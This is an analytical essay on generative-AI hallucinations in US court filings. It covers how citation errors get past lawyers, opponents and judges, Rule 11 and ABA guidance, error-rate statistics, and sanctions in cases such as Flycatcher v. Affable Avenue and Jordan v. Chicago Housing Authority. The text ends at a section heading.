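# AI tools and human checking in litigation: who still verifies, and how much error is acceptable

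## How litigation catches errors and where AI tools enter

Litigation is the settling of disputes by courts. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, much of it consists of written argument from earlier decisions. A lawyer who wants a ruling cites past cases, and the judge relies on those cases being real and meaning what the lawyer claims. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, lawyers, judges and people without lawyers have turned to generative AI for this work. These AI tools produce new text by predicting likely words, and they can suggest cases, write arguments and compare a draft with its sources. They also hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact. A court paper may then contain a fabricated authority (a case, statute or quotation that does not exist) or a misrepresented authority (a real source cited for something it does not support).

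Court papers contained errors long before AI. Courts have relied on several people reading the same citation before it can affect a result, rather than on lawyers making no errors. AI tools raise the questions of whether those people still read the citations and, if they don't, how much error is acceptable in legal work.

### The checks on a single citation

Suppose a company asks a US federal court to dismiss a lawsuit, and the plaintiff's lawyers want to cite an appeal-court decision in response. A junior lawyer finds the decision and writes the sentence that relies on it. The same lawyer should then cite-check it, which means opening the source to confirm that it exists, matches the quotation and supports the point, then checking that it is still good law. The last step needs a citator, a database of later decisions that overturned or weakened a case. Commercial citators require paid subscriptions,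 as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the non-profit Free Law Project. A client billed by the hour pays for the junior lawyer's time. Under a contingency fee, where the lawyers take a share of any recovery, the firm bears that cost and has more reason to economise.

A supervising lawyer, whose time is more expensive, reads the draft next and may well focus on the argument, assuming that someone else has checked the cited cases. A second reader inside the firm can still catch many errors. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana injury case from May 2026 in which a lawyer said that a law clerk had found fabricated quotations in his first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the new version without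 reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that the cited decisions either did not contain or did not support, and fined him $1,000.

Somebody then signs the paper. Signing takes seconds, but the signer vouches for it and risks a sanction, a penalty a court imposes for misconduct in a case.

Opposing lawyers are the first readers with a motive to find errors in a filing. They look up the cases it cites because they have to answer them, and their client pays for that research unless the court orders someone else to pay. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a Massachusetts insurance dispute in which a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs after three filings with inaccurate and fictitious citations. An opponent who has no lawyer, or too little at stake to pay for the research, may never check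 the citations.

A judge's law clerk, usually a recent law graduate, looks up the authorities while preparing a memo or a draft ruling, and the judge reads and decides. Taxpayers pay both salaries, and litigants in other cases wait longer while the clerk and judge do this work. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) records judges' complaints that fake citations distract from the merits of their cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of citation errors, found that courts have described opponents, clerks and judges as badly placed to do a filer's checking.

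The last check is the appeal. The losing side must pay a second round of legal fees and often wait many months, and a party who settles or runs out of money never appeals. Appeals do catch errors that began in the court itself. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 a federal appeal court threw out an injunction in a case where a judge's earlier order contained AI-generated fictions.

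The protection that a chain of readers gives depends on whether they work independently. Suppose each of three readers would miss one false citation in five. If all three open the case, 0.8% of false citations get past them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third readers trust the first, 20% do. AI tools now enter the chain as researcher, drafter and sometimes checker, and their fluent prose gives later readers a reason to assume that someone has already checked the citations. People tend to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than its error rate calls for, which psychologists call automation bias.

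Public concern began with *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. The plaintiff's lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, opposed a motion to dismiss with research from ChatGPT, because their firm's subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists at least six invented rulings in their papers, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Both checks inside the firm failed, and the opposing counsel and the court caught the errors instead. When questioned, the lawyers stood by the cases and filed purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, recorded in his *Order to Show Cause* (2023) that the clerk of the appeal court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed it had had no case with a party of that name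 since 2010. On 22 June 2023 Castel found bad faith, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared falsely on an opinion. His ruling, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, listed the opponent's wasted time and money among the harms.

### What a signature certifies

Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, a lawyer or a litigant without one (*pro se* in US usage) who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its contentions have support. Legal contentions need support in existing law or in a non-frivolous argument for changing it, and factual contentions need evidence or a likelihood that evidence will be found. The standard is objective, so good faith alone is not enough, although some courts require proof of bad faith when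 the judge raises the matter without a motion from the opponent. A law firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers sign.

"Reasonable" leaves room for a lawyer who has two days to answer an emergency motion or must take a client's word about facts. It leaves much less room for unchecked citations, since anyone with a database can look up a case in minutes and it is hard to think of an excuse for not doing so. Still, the rule sets no number of citations that a lawyer may leave unopened and no error rate below which an inquiry counts as reasonable.

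The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, addressed AI tools in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Its ethics opinions are advisory, but state bars often follow them. Vaquill (2026), a seller of legal data, quotes the opinion as saying that the degree of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". This opinion too sets no numerical standard. Under it, managing lawyers must also set clear policies on the use of such tools.

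The ABA allowed that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less independent verification, particularly where the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Mississippi's bar adopted the sentence word for word, and an article in the National Law Review calls the guidance wrong. In the ABA's favour, its example is brainstorming, where a bad suggestion does little harm, and Rule 11 still governs whatever a lawyer files. The appeal to experience is harder to defend, because a lawyer who has used a tool for a year without opening the cases it cites has no evidence about its accuracy. A federal appeal court warned in *United States v. Farris* (2026), where counsel had used a Westlaw product, that the risk remains even when trusted legal technology companies sponsor the tool.

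### Why a language model writes citations for cases that do not exist

A chatbot runs on a language model, which its developers train on a very large body of text to predict which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. The model writes by making that prediction repeatedly. A US citation has a rigid form: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model that has processed many thousands of citations can fill in each part with something plausible. Charlotin told AFP that citations are easy to copy because they always follow one format. This process does not include checking the finished citation against a list of real cases.

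Famous cases appear so often in training text that a model tends to reproduce their details correctly. An obscure appeal from 1993 may appear only a handful of times, too few for the model to learn its volume and page numbers, and someone who asks for authority on a narrow point is asking for that sort of case. If no supporting decision exists, the most likely continuation of the text still looks like one. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge quoted in Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, described the technology as designed to produce coherent text rather than the "right" answer. The same mechanism explains the purported opinions in *Mata*. When a user asks an unaided chatbot to supply or confirm a case, it generates text without searching for the case.

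In retrieval-augmented generation, the tool first searches a database of real documents, and the model then writes its answer from the passages found. Names and numbers can then come from records, so wholly invented cases should become rarer. But the search may still return the wrong case, and the model may overstate what a case decided or add a sentence that no retrieved passage supports. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Judges' complaints seem to be shifting from invented cases toward subtler errors, as one would expect. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) quotes a federal appeal court's remark in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations.

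### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five kinds that take different amounts of work to find. The examples below come from US court papers, except the wrong page number, which the researchers made by altering a genuine brief.

| Kind of error | Example | How a checker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | An unrepresented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | Search for the case |
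| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | Compare the name with the number |
| Wrong page | A brief refers to page 511 of a decision for a passage on page 514. | Open the page |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado put a sentence about courts' power to police themselves in quotation marks and credited it to *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), which does not contain it. | Search the decision for the words |
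| Misstated holding | A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* (2007) for a rule that plaintiffs must identify the exact defamatory words. The decision does not address the point. | Read the decision |

A free lookup tool can catch the errors in the top row and much of the next. Catching those in the bottom row requires someone to read the decision and understand the argument it is meant to support. Hicks adds two faults that fall outside the five: reliance on a real decision that a later court has set aside, and a weak argument, such as a needless concession, in a brief whose citations are all sound.

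Two measures describe how good a check is. Recall is the share of false citations that the check finds, and precision is the share of flagged citations that are false. If a brief has four false citations and a checker flags six citations, three of them false, its recall is 75% and its precision 50%. More false citations reach the court when recall is low, while a lawyer using a checker with low precision wastes time on false alarms and soon learns to ignore the flags. Both measures also apply to document searches, with relevant documents in place of false citations.

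### What the case counts can and cannot measure

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he found little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The count rose from 1,455 in mid-May 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

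When Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries, or 68%, came from the United States. AFP reported in June, when the total was 1,600, that Canada had the next most with 173, followed by Australia with 74 and Britain with 59. The US leads partly because its court records are easier to search. Unrepresented litigants account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill's count, the entries for lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

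The number of cases per quarter may have started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, and Charlotin credits better models and tools. Some of the fall is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the database. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, yet the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and the counts for the latest quarters are likely to rise in the same way.

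*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, examined 114 US cases with court orders from June 2023 to October 2025, leaving out 160 that involved unrepresented litigants. Of the 129 law firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, including ChatGPT in 18 and Westlaw's AI products in six. The 90% share for solo and small practices does not establish that they are more careless than larger firms, because they make up much of the American profession. Without their share of all court filings, nobody can say how overrepresented they are.

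The whole database has the same gap. An error rate needs a denominator, here the number of filings prepared with AI tools, which no court records. The numerator is also incomplete, because it omits false citations that no one noticed, that lawyers quietly withdrew, or that judges ignored without writing about them. If there had been ten million AI-assisted filings and courts had caught every bad one, 2,334 cases would mean an error rate of about 0.02%. If there had been one million and courts had caught one bad filing in ten, the rate would be about 2.3%, a hundred times higher. The count is compatible with both. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, which is fair for the cases courts have written up, but no one knows how many they missed.

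Surveys of lawyers give a rough idea of how the denominator is growing. In 2026, 62% of Texas attorneys reported using AI, up from 30% in 2024, most commonly for legal research, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Legal Newsline's *Survey* reports that the bar wrote to a random sample of 30,000 attorneys and only 1,553 (5%) replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. Other surveys found similar levels of use. The Daily Record's *How are MD attorneys using AI in practices?* (2026) cites a poll by the software vendor 8am in which 69% of US legal professionals reported using AI, and a survey of 2022 law graduates in which 48% called AI an essential part of their daily work and 22% did not use it at work. In Texas, adoption was 87% in firms of 25 or more attorneys and 64% in smaller ones, so heavier use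 by small firms does not explain why they dominate Pfefferkorn's sample. Larger firms may have more second readers and better databases, or their mistakes may reach a judge less often.

### Three meanings of "margin of error"

The Texas bar reports a margin of error of plus or minus 2%, which measures sampling uncertainty, as in a poll. When people ask what margin of error is acceptable in legal work, they may mean any of three other things.

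One measure of error is the share of false statements in a filing. The lawyer chose to include each citation, and a reader can open the source to see whether it is right or wrong. The case for tolerating a fabricated authority is therefore very weak, whatever the error rate of the tool that produced it.

Another error rate is the share of relevant items that a search misses. In discovery, the stage at which parties must find and hand over relevant documents, a search may run through millions of emails, and no method finds everything at a cost that anyone would pay. The accepted level of recall, the share of relevant documents found, is therefore well below 100%. A party that hands over 80% of the relevant documents after a careful search may well have done its duty, but it would be a scandal if only 80% of the cases cited in a brief existed.

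The phrase can also refer to wrong judgments: a lawyer concedes a point that the client could have won, or a judge draws the wrong conclusion from accurate sources. Often there is no authoritative answer to check against, and experienced lawyers disagree about the right decision. A lawyer can also make false statements in a filing and still be right about the case. The Louisiana judge who found seven bad quotations still granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin knows of other lawyers who won despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Appeal courts already tolerate some wrong judgments. They leave many discretionary rulings alone unless the judge clearly went outside the reasonable range, and they disregard mistakes that did not affect the outcome.

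## Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue: a brief checked only by AI

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), a trademark case in Manhattan federal court, the lawyer Steven Feldman said he had left the checking of a brief's citations to AI programs. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Feldman put false citations into two more filings after others had pointed out the first ones, and his client lost the case as a result.

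### Three filings in seven weeks

Flycatcher Corp. and Flycatcher Toys sued a group of companies and individuals for trademark infringement, unfair competition and related claims. Feldman represented one defendant, Affable Avenue, and on 20 June 2025 he asked the court to dismiss the claims against it. Another defendant, Top Experience, filed its own motion to dismiss the same day.

Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, found the errors within two days, although he and Feldman were on the same side of the argument. He emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 non-existent cases and eight real decisions that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. Feldman replied that he had given up a legal database because of its cost and was "unable to verify certain citations". He then asked MacMull to "run" a new draft, which MacMull and later the judge took as a request to cite-check it. MacMull refused. Feldman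 falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem, and MacMull reported it himself on 26 June.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not sanction him. He answered a day late, and his response included a long passage about the scribes of ancient Assyria and an extended quotation from *Fahrenheit 451*. He also compared his conduct favourably with that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, using a quotation that does not appear in the *Mata* ruling. Failla traced the quotation to a 2023 article on a law firm's website. She refused to let him replace the original brief and called him to a hearing.

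On 8 August, two weeks before the hearing, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeal court in Washington. One of the two references he gave leads to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute about federal rules for pet shops. He had meant a decision of New York's highest court with a similar name, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit. He called the mistake a clerical error introduced "during a final verification" of the citations. To prove that the Comcast case existed, he sent a screenshot of search results, but the case shown there had a different citation and concerned credit reporting.

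Failla questioned Feldman under oath on 22 August. He said he had looked for cases on vLex, a research service with AI features, and then through Google. He ran some of his arguments through vLex, put the brief through Paxton AI, which he used as a cite-checker, and then had AI check it again. He knew of a bar association library where he could use Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, but said he hadn't had time to go. He conceded that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60, or 23%.

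### Why three rounds of AI review are not an independent check

Failla did not believe all of this. Feldman suggested that one of the automated reviews had introduced the false citations, but she found that explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had generated them and that he had never properly verified them. The case is therefore poor evidence of how well vLex or Paxton AI checks a brief. Nobody knows, also, how many briefs go through several AI reviews and come out without errors. Feldman offered his account as an excuse, but Failla held that he would have broken Rule 11 even if it were all true, because he would still have submitted cases without reading them.

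A second check adds protection to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. Opening the cited decision does this well, because the court's text is independent of the process that produced the brief. An AI review may never open the decision, since a chatbot without access to a legal database can only judge whether a citation looks plausible.

Further rounds also add little if the programs miss the same errors. Feldman had told MacMull in June that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations, the reference numbers that Westlaw gives to decisions missing from the printed law reports. Suppose a brief contains 100 false citations and each of three tools misses 20 of them, including the same 15 Westlaw references that none of the tools can look up. Three rounds would leave about 15 false citations in the brief, and more rounds would not remove them. If the tools' misses were unrelated,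 three rounds would leave fewer than one.

An AI reviewer asked to improve a draft may also replace a correct citation with a false one, which a person checking the source would not do. Feldman's own theory is that this is what went wrong. The first two rounds of review can't catch an error introduced in the third, so someone has to check the text after the last AI edit. Tools built to look up each citation in a database avoid some of these problems, but a matching name and number does not establish that the case supports the argument.

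The Louisiana lawyer made a simpler version of the mistake when he asked Claude to correct fabricated quotations that his law clerk had found. A chatbot told that a quotation is wrong can easily write another one that fits the sentence. The clerk had checked only the earlier draft, and the lawyer filed the new one without reading it or returning it to the clerk. He had believed the output was accurate, according to the order described by The Straits Times. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI-assisted practice.

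### Bad faith and carelessness

Failla wrote that she did not oppose the use of AI in legal research and writing. She objected to Feldman's refusal to verify what he filed and to his evasions afterwards. She could punish him under Rule 11 and under the court's inherent authority over its own cases. Because she had raised the matter herself, both required her to find subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyer actually knew or intended. Rule 11 normally applies an objective standard.

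There are good reasons for the stricter test. When an opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing the paper within 21 days. When the judge raises sanctions on their own initiative, the lawyer has no such chance, and the judge acts as accuser, fact-finder and sentencer.

Failla relied on conscious avoidance, which means that a person is aware of a high probability that something is true and chooses not to find out. She therefore did not need to prove that Feldman knew each case was fake. In her view, he at least realised how likely his use of AI was to produce faulty citations. Unlike a careless lawyer who means to open every case and overlooks one, Feldman knew that his tools could not verify some of his citations, had a library where he could check them, and filed anyway.

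The boundary is less clear than this suggests. *Mata* was two years old by June 2025 and had been widely reported, so one could argue that any lawyer who files unchecked AI output is avoiding an answer he could easily get. By that reasoning, most carelessness with AI would count as bad faith. The inference is weakest for Feldman's first brief and very strong for the two filings that followed a warning. The Louisiana lawyer is harder to classify. He had been told that his draft contained fabricated quotations, which is more specific notice than Feldman had in June, but he apparently trusted the correction.

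*Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors* (Steele, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer for two motions full of AI-generated mistakes. The judge found "subjective bad faith" even though the lawyer had expressed remorse and promised to change how he verified his work.

### The client who lost

Bad faith was enough for a fine, but before ending the case Failla also considered whether Feldman's misconduct had harmed others or formed a pattern, whether he had corrected it, and whether he was likely to repeat it. All four factors counted against him, and she gave particular weight to the pattern. On 5 February 2026 she struck out Affable's motion and entered a default judgment. Affable lost without a ruling on its defence, and the court will set the damages later.

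The obvious objection to the default judgment is that it punished the client for its lawyer's fault. Failla made no finding that Affable knew about the false citations, and people hire lawyers because they can't do legal work themselves. Rule 11 bars courts from fining a represented client for its lawyer's unsupported legal arguments, and a default judgment can cost a client far more than a fine.

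Failla took her answer from *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, a 1962 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that parties are bound by the acts of the lawyers they choose. The rule makes sense, because if clients could disown their lawyers' conduct, the consequences would fall on opponents, who had no say in hiring them. But *Link* explains why a court may put the loss on the client, and is less helpful on whether Failla needed to do so. She wrote that she had carefully considered whether a lesser sanction would suffice, but she did not discuss removing Feldman and giving Affable time to find another lawyer, which would have stopped the false citations with much less harm to the client.

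*Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that Affable's remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against Feldman. To win much, Affable would normally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result in the trademark case, and it would then have to collect the money.

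Later events suggest that collecting compensation from Feldman could be difficult. On 9 October 2026 Failla ordered him to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work on the false citations. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, and that Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practises alone and has limited ability to pay. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, the figures imply about 73 hours of work. Feldman argued that the work had been unnecessary, but Failla disagreed because courts depend on lawyers to report false citations by others. Feldman had also given MacMull's side the "runaround" when they first tried to collect, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. If $43,000 strained his finances, he probably could not compensate a client for a lost lawsuit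 unless insurance covered it.

### How courts scale the penalty

Most courts impose much less than a default judgment, and the number of false citations is a poor guide to the penalty. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined Heather Hersh $2,500, or about $119 per error. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in Hersh's reply brief. One of those misstatements was that a decision had overturned sanctions, when it had upheld them.

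Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. She did not admit using AI until they asked her directly, and then said that it had only helped her organise the brief. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Her side still won the appeal, which challenged about $33,000 in sanctions against a colleague, Shawn Jaffer, and his firm for suing without a proper investigation. The court had already identified the fabricated quotations when it set those sanctions aside in January, so, unlike Failla, it kept the merits separate from the lawyer's misconduct.

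The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, was harsher in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. It fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay legal fees. It also ruled that courts may ask lawyers how they prepared a brief. Without that power, courts would find it hard to distinguish bad faith from carelessness, because a judge cannot tell from a false citation whether anyone tried to check it. A judge can learn which tool the lawyers used and who opened the cases without learning much about the client's secrets, though lawyers may feel that their drafting methods are confidential.

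Some lawyers give no useful answer to such questions. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, decided in the same Manhattan court as *Flycatcher*, Tricia Lindsay described her "typical" process of checking every case by hand but never explained where the fabricated cases in her two briefs had come from. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein found it obviously false that she had made those checks, since any one of them would have exposed the fakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). He fined her $2,500.

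Courts impose much heavier sanctions for repeated errors. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado libel case over the 2020 US election, two defence lawyers filed a brief with nearly 30 defective citations. Judge Nina Wang first imposed sanctions of $6,000, or roughly $200 a citation. After the trial, she imposed another $5,000 because the defence had misdescribed a single decision, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reports. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* covers another Manhattan case, in which a company called LiveVideo kept filing motions with hallucinated cases after the judge had restricted further motions. The judge struck out the motions and granted the defendants' request for sanctions in full. An earlier filing in that case still contained a line from an AI tool offering "a revised and more coherent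 version of the text".

At the lenient end, a federal judge in Kentucky did not sanction two lawyers whose brief contained AI errors. Sawicki (2026), in *Judge Says Warning 'Sufficient Deterrent,' Nixing AI Sanctions*, reports that they had clean records and had shown enough remorse.

Candour, repetition and a lawyer's record explain much of the variation in penalties, but not all of it. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $10,000 for at least 15 fabricated cases and nine invented quotations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reports that he apologised, said he had been seriously ill, and blamed an "unverified search engine" that his staff had used despite an office policy against AI research. He still paid four times as much as Hersh, whom the Fifth Circuit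 had found evasive. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in *LeTennier* a New York appeal court ordered the lawyer to pay $5,000 for the hallucinations and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. Judges have wide discretion and no fixed scale of penalties, so a lawyer can't predict the penalty from the errors alone.

*Couvrette*, another Oregon case, reportedly cost about $110,000. Totals that large can include the other side's legal bills, which depend on hourly rates and the length of the dispute as well as on how badly the lawyer behaved. MacMull's award, for example, was meant to pay him for his time, and it was more than 15 times Hersh's fine.

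### Whether the source of an error should matter

In September 2026, a judge of the US Court of International Trade ordered a Chinese company and its lawyers to explain some "outlandish" claims in a brief from the company's challenge to an import duty on boom lifts. The judge suspected AI hallucinations, according to *CIT Judge Threatens Sanctions Over Possible Hallucinations* (McLoone, 2026). *'Outlandish' Errors Not AI Hallucinations, Attys Tell CIT* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the three lawyers said they had made simple mistakes without using AI. On 14 October the judge accepted that these were editing errors and imposed no sanctions, but criticised the lawyers' "sloppiness" (McLoone, 2026).

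It is not obvious that this should have made a difference. A false statement wastes as much of a judge's time whoever or whatever wrote it, and Rule 11 does not mention AI. In an earlier order in *Coomer*, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026), Wang wrote that lawyers must confirm their authorities whether or not they used generative AI. The defence lawyer in that case, Mr Kachouroff, said that he had cite-checked the brief, had used no AI apart from Westlaw, and had simply made an error. He had twice attributed a Kansas trial-court decision to a federal appeal court, and the decision did not support his point. Wang doubted that the error was only human, but she did not need to settle that question to sanction him. Leniency towards human error also rewards lawyers for denying that they used AI, and such denials are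 hard to disprove.

On the other hand, the source of an error is evidence of whether anyone read the case. A lawyer who has read a decision can still mistype its volume number or attach the wrong name to it while cutting a draft, but nobody can have read a decision that does not exist. Gorenstein drew a similar distinction in *Jimenez-Fogarty*. He counted only citations that Lindsay or a machine must have made up, and left out typing errors and even real cases that she had badly mischaracterised. The source also helps predict whether the error will recur. An editing slip may never happen again, while a method like Feldman's will go on producing false citations until he changes it.

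A court would therefore do better to ask whether someone opened each source and read the final text before filing. AI use makes that less likely, but it doesn't settle the matter either way. The Kentucky lawyers escaped sanctions for AI errors, and Kachouroff was sanctioned for one he called human. By this standard, the trade court's leniency is easy to defend if the three lawyers had read their sources and mixed them up in a late edit, but harder to defend if nobody reread the brief afterward, because the Louisiana lawyer's quotations reached the court in the same way.

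## An Illinois post-trial brief that passed through several reviewers

Feldman practised alone, so no colleague could catch what he missed. At a large firm, several lawyers may read a brief before it reaches the court. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), a team of partners at Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers, missed a fabricated case in a post-trial brief. Judge Thomas Cushing of the Circuit Court of Cook County ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and its lead trial lawyer, Larry Mason, to pay $10,000. He did not fine Danielle Malaty, the partner who had used ChatGPT.

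### How the false case reached the court

In January 2025 a jury awarded $24 million against the Chicago Housing Authority because lead paint in its apartments had left two children with brain damage. Cushing had barred the agency from suggesting that the lead came from somewhere else, such as soil or painted train supports, unless an expert linked that source to the children's illness. Mason kept raising the theory in front of the jury anyway. On 17 March his firm filed a post-trial motion that challenged the ruling and cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a nonexistent case in which the Illinois Supreme Court had supposedly allowed such evidence.

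Malaty had researched and drafted parts of the motion and sent her work to another partner, Daniel Woods. William O'Connell, who co-led the firm's appellate group, headed the team that prepared the motion. Mason received a nearly finished draft, gave it "a final look-through" to catch typing errors and check facts about the trial, and sent it to the client. His colleagues then sent the final version to his assistant, who filed it using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

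Everyone in this chain could assume someone else had checked the law. Malaty said she knew ChatGPT could hallucinate, but not that it could invent whole cases, and that she expected several layers of review. Woods and O'Connell had a draft from a partner with eleven years' experience, which probably looked safer than a trainee's. Cushing declined to sanction them and did not explain what they had checked. Mason relied on O'Connell's expertise and planned to read the cases when he prepared to argue the motion. Nobody seems to have asked a particular person to open the cases.

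This is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because they expect the others to act. Adding reviewers can therefore make the problem worse. The reviewers in this case could have seen that something was wrong without a database, because the firm described *Mack* as a Supreme Court decision but cited the reports of Illinois's intermediate appeal court.

Mason reasonably argued that nobody could expect the lead lawyer to cite-check 58 cases. Cushing did not base his decision on a duty to read them all, but he held that a reasonable inquiry must at least include reading a newly discovered, favourable case on the trial's central evidentiary dispute. Illinois's Rule 137, the state's counterpart to Rule 11, places that duty on the signer, so it did not apply to Malaty. Cushing advised firms to have the lawyer who did the work, or actively supervised it, sign the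 document. That lawyer is more likely to know whether anyone has read the cases.

### One false citation in 58

At a hearing on 17 July, Mason told Cushing three times that the problem was a single case, and called *Mack* "surplusage". One false citation in 58 is an error rate of 1.7%. Five days later, the families' lawyers filed a motion listing fourteen places in the same brief where the firm had cited decisions for points they did not support. For example, the firm claimed that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a cut to an excessive jury award in one case, but the court had refused to reduce the $12 million verdict. The firm cited another decision for the same point, but that court had ordered a new trial because the damages were too low.

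The firm withdrew six of the fourteen. If each concerns a different case, adding those six to *Mack* gives an error rate of 12%, and adding all fourteen gives 26%. Mason's 1.7% therefore included only errors that someone had already pointed out. Calculating a brief's real error rate requires the same cite-check that the figure is supposed to excuse skipping.

Even an accurate percentage would be a poor measure of the harm. *Mack* concerned the ruling that the agency most wanted to overturn, and several of the misstated decisions supported its argument for reducing the damages. Cushing struck both parts of the motion, so the agency lost those arguments through its lawyers' conduct. He also refused a new trial. Including the families' legal fees, the agency owed nearly $32.2 million, according to Beecher Local's *Judge* (2025).

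The percentage of bad citations is useful for planning a check because it affects how likely a small sample is to include one. If 15 of 58 citations are bad, a reviewer who opens five at random has a 79% chance of finding at least one. If only one is bad, the chance is about 9%. A quick spot check would probably have found a bad citation in this brief, but a clean spot check cannot show that every citation is sound.

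The lawyers' search also turned up errors in two earlier filings, including a second non-existent case in a request for more time. Above the Law's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews As One Fake Case Turns Into Litany* (2025) points out that the families had not opposed the request, so they had little reason to examine it. The request's errors went unnoticed for more than five months. By contrast, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd*, opponents who had to answer a brief reported its fictitious citations within five days.

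AI may not have caused all of these errors. The firm blamed it for the two non-existent cases and left the other misstatements unexplained. Cushing was more concerned with what the lawyers did after the families exposed *Mack* on 20 May. They had 58 days before the hearing to read the cases in the motion, which works out to one case a day. Under Illinois's professional conduct rules, a supervising lawyer who learns of a colleague's misconduct must act while the damage can still be limited. Cushing found that Mason and the firm's leadership had failed to do so.

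The families' lawyer spent 59.5 hours on the false citations. Cushing valued that time at $1,000 an hour, so Mason and the firm had to pay $59,500 between them. Admitting errors promptly can lead to a very different result. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that quickly admitted two AI-generated citations and satisfied the court with voluntary steps.

### Why the firm's AI policy did not help

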